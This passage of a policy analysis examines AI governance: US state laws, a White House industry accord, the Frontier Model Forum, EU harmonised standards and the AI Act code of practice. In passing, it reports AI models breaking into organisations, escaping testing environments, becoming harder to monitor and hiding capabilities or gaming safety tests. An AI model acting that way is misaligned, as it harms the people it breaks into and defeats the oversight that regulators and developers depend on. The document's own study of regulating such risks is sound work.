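Governments elsewhere have also turned to pledges. By 10 November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral had signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the call "lacks teeth" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

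### The laws behind the pledges

California, New York and Illinois have gone beyond voluntary pledges and passed laws. California's SB 53, which follows the "trust but verify" approach, came first and, as Ziosi and colleagues note, inspired the other two.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
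| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audit as the first of its kind in a state law.

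These laws support the accord in two ways. A company that will have to pay for an Illinois audit in 2028 gives up little by starting one in 2026, which makes that part of the promise easier to keep. SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so if a company wrote the accord's four layers into its framework, California could penalise it for dropping them. Whether a signatory has done so is one sign of how seriously it takes the accord.

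Progress in Congress has been slower. On the day the companies signed the accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill to create an AI safety board, though they might have blocked it even without the accord. In November Representative Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set national minimum rules. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies became public the same week.

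### How strong is the threat of law?

The incentive model compares the cost of keeping a promise with the expected loss from breaking it, which combines the expected penalty and the risk of a new law. When keeping the promise costs $10 million, five equal firms only just keep it, because each expects to lose $10.5 million by breaking it. With six firms, as in the accord, each firm's share of the blame is smaller, so the expected loss falls to about $8.8 million and breaking the promise becomes the better choice.

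In a more realistic example, still with invented figures, an auditor finds a fault in a new model. Fixing it would delay the release by a month and cost the company $500 million in sales. If the company releases the model anyway, there is a 10% chance that somebody outside finds out. The release would also break a state law that carries a $1 million fine. A strict federal law would cost the company $2 billion, and the company's breach makes that law five percentage points more likely.

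- Expected fine: 10% of $1 million, or $100,000.
- Expected loss from a new law: 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million.

Together these come to about a fifth of the cost of the delay, so the company releases the model. It would wait if its breach raised the chance of the law by 25 percentage points, or if the fine were $4 billion, which is 4,000 times New York's maximum for a first violation. When Anthropic went public in November, investors valued it at $1.3 trillion.

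The example leaves out customers, lawsuits and staff who might resign, and these can matter more than a fine. A company whose model hacked its users would soon lose them. Some AI failures, like accidents at chemical plants, hurt the company that causes them, and the accord has the best chance of preventing those. It will do less to prevent harm that falls mainly on other people, or that nobody can trace to a particular model.

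One company's breach of the accord would probably not move Congress far, judging by the day it was signed. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Trump promised that morning never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and that the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps", and by October Trump's task force had begun to talk about compulsory incident reports. The states are also moving faster than Congress, so a scandal at one of the signatories could influence California lawmakers more than federal ones.

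The threat of a law gives a company a reason to keep its voluntary pledges if it expects the rules to be expensive. But a careful developer may prefer a law because it would bind its rivals too, and then the threat gives it no extra reason to keep its pledges. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leading developers first wanted federal oversight.

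The threat seems real but too weak and too distant to make a company give up a profitable release. Short and Toffel found that firms kept their voluntary commitments better when regulators watched them closely. The accord sets up no regular government inspections, so most of the monitoring will have to come from the state laws.

### Do they count as collaborative governance?

| Criterion | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord |
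|---|---|---|
| A public body starts it | No | Yes |
| Non-state parties take part | Yes, six companies | Yes, six companies |
| They help to decide | Yes, they decide alone | Yes, each for itself |
| Formal forum that meets as a group | Yes | Partly, through promised company meetings |
| Aims at consensus | Probably | Unclear |
| Public matter | Yes | Yes |

The Forum is self-regulation, because companies founded and oversee it and no public agency has a vote. It may still be good self-regulation, but findings about watershed groups provide little evidence about that, and the record of Responsible Care is more relevant.

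The accord is harder to classify because a president called the meeting and signed the document. But the companies are responsible for keeping the promises and holding the regular meetings on standards. The government's role in decisions seems to have largely ended with the signing, unless the new task force takes one on. The accord is best described as self-regulation with government sponsorship, and Trump himself called it self-policing.

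On the five conditions, they rate as follows.

| Condition | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to take part | Moderate: shared warnings help every member | Moderate to join, weak to comply |
| Balanced power and knowledge | Weak: the public has no seat | Weak: only the company has to see its audits |
| Trust | Moderate among members | Weak |
| Suitable leadership | Moderate: permanent staff, but the members are in charge | Unclear |
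| Sound forum rules | Weak to moderate: clear entry rules, little openness | Weak: no timetable, no publication, no penalty |

The Forum scores better on trust mainly because its members have worked together since 2023 on problems they share. No AI company gains when a criminal learns to get past everybody's safeguards, so sharing warnings is a natural small win. The accord's signatories have less history together, and several are bitter rivals. Musk, for example, helped found OpenAI and later sued it. The trust ratings are the least certain because nobody has published a survey of the people involved.

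### What public agencies and civil society would change

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a chance to do better with a new body they are planning. They hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is reportedly modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

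FINRA works very differently from that plan, though. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Without a public agency, members of the AI version could leave whenever they liked, as members of the Frontier Model Forum can.

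If a public agency such as CAISI backed the accord and received every audit report, the chance that an outsider learned of a breach would rise from perhaps 10% to nearly 100%. A $1 million fine would still achieve little, so the agency would also need the power to impose a stronger penalty, such as delaying a release. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had similar power over nuclear operators. An agency could also assign the auditors, as the researchers in Gujarat did.

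A public agency could solve part of the competition problem too. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows companies to plan together under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate their pandemic response. A similar arrangement for AI might let developers agree on when to pause, which is risky under antitrust law without such protection.

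The drawback is that members of the Forum may tell each other things they would not tell an agency that can punish them. A confidential channel for near misses, kept separate from audits as in American aviation, could address this. The choice of agency also matters, because one that shares the White House's wish to win a race with China may be reluctant to delay an American model.

Civil society groups would bring different knowledge and fewer commercial ties. Giving them seats would probably not achieve much by itself, as MSI Integrity's review of 40 such schemes suggests. A group would also need money for technical staff, access to the audit reports, and enough votes to put on the agenda subjects that the companies would rather avoid. Organisations that AI models have already broken into would be good candidates. Hugging Face, for example, understands the technology and has experienced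 such a break-in.

Some of this needs no new institution. The six signatories could publish their auditors' names, what each auditor had access to, and a summary of what it found. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 anyway. If one company published first, the others would find it harder to justify not doing so.

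## Standards bodies and the EU code of practice

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a standards body of their own, but older bodies are already writing standards for AI. In the EU, following one of these standards can be enough to satisfy the law. The most advanced models come under a separate code of practice, which independent experts drafted in about nine months.

### How a standard gets legal force

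A technical standard sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as cutting the thread of a screw or keeping a factory's safety records. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, treats ranking job applicants with software as a high-risk use, so a firm that sells such software has to manage risks, use suitable data and let people oversee the software. The Act leaves the question of how many checks are enough to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request.

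The European Commission described most of the steps in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. Request. The Commission asks a standards organisation for standards on particular legal requirements. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France.
2. Drafting. Experts write the text in a joint committee, JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The experts join through their national bodies.
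3. Public enquiry. The national bodies collect comments on the draft. ETUC (2025), the European Trade Union Confederation, explains that people in a member country can comment without belonging to their national body.
4. Vote. The experts deal with the comments, the national bodies vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. Assessment. Commission officials check the standard against the Act. Their checklist asks, for example, whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices.
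6. Citation. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Citation creates a "presumption of conformity". If the Lyon firm follows the cited standard, the authorities must presume it meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

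The firm may ignore the standard, but it must then devise and defend its own way of complying. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, most firms can't realistically do without the presumption of conformity.

### Three bodies with different powers

| Body | Who decides | Legal force of its work |
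|---|---|---|
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Europe's national standards bodies | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission cites a standard |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies worldwide | None, unless a law or contract adopts a standard |
| NIST | The agency itself, after public comment | None, unless a law or contract refers to its work |

NIST, the US agency that houses the government's AI testing centre, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It advises organisations on how to find, measure and manage AI risks. NIST held workshops and took comments on drafts but wrote the final text itself, so Ansell and Gash would call this consultation. Some legislators have since given the framework legal weight. In Texas, for instance, following it can help a company defend itself in court if the company found and fixed its own violation.

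SC 42 is the AI committee of the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. Its work matters in Europe because CEN and CENELEC often adopt international standards. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that CEN adopted 35% of its standards directly from ISO and CENELEC adopted 81% of its standards directly from IEC. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC ones.

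At the time of that report, a Huawei vice president chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. Of the seven ISO/IEC standards that listed an editor, six listed someone from a company. A firm that edits the international text can therefore shape the European one before JTC 21 meets.

The two committees clashed over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The standard addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. If the Lyon firm's software unfairly rejected older applicants, a firm following the organisational approach might weigh the harm to them against the profit it would lose by fixing the fault. The Commission ruled that 42001 could not satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system.

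### What is finished, and why the rest is late

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, due in April 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC say the work will run into 2026 |
| Mid-2025 | The Commission sets a new deadline of August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | They adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
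| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |

*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es) reports that the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October. It was the first standard to give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and it came about a year and a half after the original deadline for the full set of standards. JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 under development, according to a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Most of the 18 don't help a firm prove compliance, because they include technical reports and documents on topics such as the competence of AI ethicists.

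The standards were delayed partly because the work was new. Earlier harmonised standards mostly dealt with product safety, such as whether a toy burns, and engineers can agree on a test for that. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and there is no agreed measure of how much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

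The fight over 42001 also delayed the quality management work by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Some people it interviewed suspected that large technology companies caused the delay on purpose because those companies preferred to work at the international level. That is possible but unproven, and a company that sells in Europe also has reasons to want clear rules early. The study of the IETF found that commercial rivalry can slow a consensus committee even if nobody intends to stall it.

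In October 2025 the technical boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Small groups write faster, but the experts most likely to be already active are those whose employers pay for their time. Outsiders can still object during the public enquiry, though by then the drafts already contain the main choices.

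Lawmakers responded by postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which were to apply from August 2026. An amending regulation adopted in 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for the rest, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time.

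The postponement was fair to the Lyon firm, which would otherwise have had to guess what the authorities would accept. But the committee's members lost nothing by missing the deadline, and any member that wanted weaker rules gained 16 months without the rules. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plan to do so, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. A promise to publish specifications by a fixed date would give reluctant members a reason to agree.

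### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, and under their code of conduct, participants may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources, and found 143 people who said they were involved or whom others described as involved.

| Group | People | Share |
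|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

On this count, companies and consultancies together made up 55%. The group couldn't confirm every membership and admits the list is incomplete. It sees no reason to expect bias in who advertises their membership, but consultants probably have more to gain from doing so than civil servants.

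In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that most experts came from industry, called this a "functional feature" of highly technical work, and said that more than 200 experts had registered. But a year later it told the Ombudsman that a survey by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had found civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents to be more than half of the experts.

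Both claims could be true. If the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn count described themselves as independents, the share outside companies would rise to 62% without anyone joining or leaving. Outsiders can't use the survey to settle the matter because its results are on an internal platform.

A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, and one expert recalled that people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions all had "the same line manager".

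There are some checks on this. A head of delegation must present the position that the national committee agreed. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. The EU funds both organisations to take part, along with one for consumers and one for the environment. But none of the four has a vote, and the trade unions' grant averages €366,000 a year for standards work on all subjects, not just AI.

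Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes made public, and it wanted consultants to name their clients. The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the public has no overriding right to see the papers behind it. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee, because they would exclude the companies that make AI systems.

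The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration, since the Commission properly reviews standards before approving them. She still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. Her decision seems to strike the right legal balance, but the Commission's final review can't replace openness from the start of drafting. An official can tell when a draft misreads the Act, but will find it harder to tell which better option a working group rejected two years earlier. Publishing participants' affiliations would be an easy first step, since it would reveal no trade secrets.

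### Drafting the code of practice

The harmonised standards cover high-risk uses such as hiring. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and puts extra duties on the most capable ones, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". Lawmakers didn't want to wait for standards on general-purpose models, so they told the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to have a code of practice ready by May 2025.

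The AI Office began work on the code in September 2024. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and 430 sent submissions. Independent experts chaired four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, risk mitigation, and governance inside companies. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote each draft and revised it after reading the comments.

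Companies that make general-purpose models also met the chairs and vice-chairs in workshops that other participants did not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory considered the drafting at least as friendly to industry as the standards committees, and its later report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, focuses on the developers' access. There was a case for the workshops, because only the developers know which safeguards are practical. But consumer groups and rights organisations couldn't answer the developers' arguments on the spot, and the chairs might hear about a safeguard's burdens without hearing from anyone who would benefit from it.

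The text changed a good deal between drafts.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Outlines the commitments and lists large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Adds detail, including indicators for measuring performance |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Shortens the text, drops the indicators and moves discrimination to a list of risks that companies need only consider |
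| Final code, July 2025 | Has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, with four compulsory risks |

The compulsory risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control over a model, hacking, and harmful manipulation. Rights groups objected to the change on discrimination. Lobbying may have caused the change, but there was also a reasonable argument for it, because discrimination usually arises when somebody uses a model for a task such as hiring, which other parts of the Act cover. The developers' access didn't get them everything they wanted, since the final text kept a general duty, with exceptions, to use independent outside evaluators, which some developers had opposed.

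DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how companies should read the eighth of the safety chapter's ten commitments. Companies have to assign people to own each risk, to support and monitor that work, and to give independent assurance about it, and their governing bodies have to oversee it all. Each of these roles needs enough staff, money, information and computing power. An assurance team without the computing power to test the latest model would not meet this requirement.

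### Who signed, and what a refusal costs

The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, had about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the duties behind it either way. A signatory can use the code to show that it meets them, and the Commission can focus on whether it follows the code. Meta, which refused to sign, has the same duties but must show compliance another way. Refusing therefore frees a company only from the code's particular methods, whereas a company that refuses to join the Frontier Model Forum avoids all of the Forum's commitments.

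### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It used its new powers that month to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

In September a journalist asked what the Commission could do about the summer's incidents with AI agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

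In October the Commission disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. By late November it had asked for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the office asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

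Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of models that escape a testing environment. The Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and the likely difficulty is that a model in testing may not be on any market yet. If companies successfully argued this, the law would not cover a model until customers could use it, which would exclude the months when its developer knew least about it. The Commission's best reply is that companies have to start managing a model's risks before they release it.

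The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the earlier example, a company would lose $500 million by delaying a release to fix a fault. If its turnover is $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, so the fine alone would deter it from releasing the faulty model only if it had more than a one in three chance of paying. At a 10% chance, the expected fine is $150 million. The power to take a model off the market probably worries companies more, since Europe is a large market.

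By late November, the Commission had announced only requests for information. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to go further where necessary, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used for training. The EU needs people who can check those declarations, because without them its chance of catching a false one may be closer to one in ten than one in three.

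### Do they count as collaborative governance?

| Criterion | JTC 21 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| A public body starts it | Partly: the standards bodies set up the committee, and the Commission requested the standards | Yes |
| Non-state parties take part | Yes | Yes |
| They help to decide | Yes, through the national bodies | Partly: the chairs decided what to adopt |
| Formal forum that meets as a group | Yes | Partly: there were joint meetings, but developers also met the chairs separately |
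| Aims at consensus | Yes | Not formally |
| Public matter | Yes | Yes |

Of all the AI bodies considered so far, JTC 21 comes closest to the definition, though it reverses the usual roles. In a typical forum, an agency bargains with the other participants. In JTC 21, Commission officials attend as observers without a vote, but they can refuse to cite the finished standard. That gives them a strong veto but little say over the text, so private parties make most of the decisions.

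The drafting of the code looks like an unusually thorough consultation. Participants could influence the text, but none could block it. This helped the chairs finish, since Google and a digital rights group would probably have taken years to agree on copyright.

The ratings on the five conditions are again judgements, and those on trust are the least certain.

| Condition | JTC 21 | Code of practice |
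|---|---|---|
| Reasons to take part | Strong for large firms, weaker for others | Fairly strong |
| Balanced power and knowledge | Weak to moderate | Moderate |
| Trust | Weak to moderate | Moderate |
| Suitable leadership | Moderate | Fairly strong |
| Sound forum rules | Moderate | Moderate |

Large firms have good reason to sit on JTC 21, since a standard close to their existing procedures saves them money for years. A charity has to pay for travel and staff to take part, and one participant from a non-profit said it took nine months to get access to the documents. Working on the code takes less of a charity's time.

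The code rates higher on balance mainly because independent experts drafted it. In JTC 21, members often start from texts that a company has already written. Bengio and his colleagues did not work for the developers and could keep a safeguard that a developer disliked. This also explains the leadership rating, although such a process depends heavily on whom the AI Office appoints.

JTC 21 has clear stages and a vote, but it works in private. The code's drafters published their drafts, so anyone could see what had changed, but there was no rule for when a participant's objection would count.

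### Which route suits which practice

| | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 41 months from the request to the first citation | Just over nine months from the opening meeting to the final text |
| Balance | Strong industry presence, with votes for national bodies only | Wide consultation, with extra access for developers |
| Legal force | Presumption of conformity | Signatories can use it to show compliance, with no presumption |

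At Anthropic's early-2026 pace of about ten weeks per model, developers would go through four generations of models while experts wrote a code and about 18 while a committee produced its first standard. This comparison somewhat overstates the code's speed advantage, because JTC 21 began before the AI Act was final and its standards have to be precise enough for a firm to test a product against them.

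The code is the better tool for practices that are still changing, such as how to find out whether a model is hiding what it can do. Researchers may replace today's test next year, and the AI Office can bring the parties back to revise the text. The code's lack of a presumption of conformity also helps. If a standard for frontier models relied on a test that models had learned to pass, a company could follow the standard, release a dangerous model and still be presumed to comply with the law.

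Standards suit practices that engineers already understand, such as quality management. Factories have used it for decades, which may be part of why EN 18286 arrived first despite the dispute over 42001. Several parts of the code might also be ready to become standards. One is the assignment of responsibility for each risk within a company, which DG CNECT's report traces to practice in other safety-critical industries. Another is the format of incident reports, since a shared format would save companies and regulators work.

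*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns against turning safety arguments into fixed rules. It studies safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear operators have used them since 1965 and must keep them up to date throughout a plant's life. A standard could require a company to maintain a safety case and have outsiders challenge it, without saying which tests the case must contain. The risk is that the company files a document nobody uses to make decisions, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

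Somebody still has to decide when a practice is settled enough to move from a code to a standard, and the UK institute will face the same question with its best-practice plan. The Commission's checklist for standards suggests a workable rule. A test is ready for a standards committee when independent laboratories consistently get the same result from applying it to the same model, and that result predicts how the model behaves in use. Few tests for deception or loss of control would meet this rule today, but a test of whether a company's monitoring was switched on probably would.
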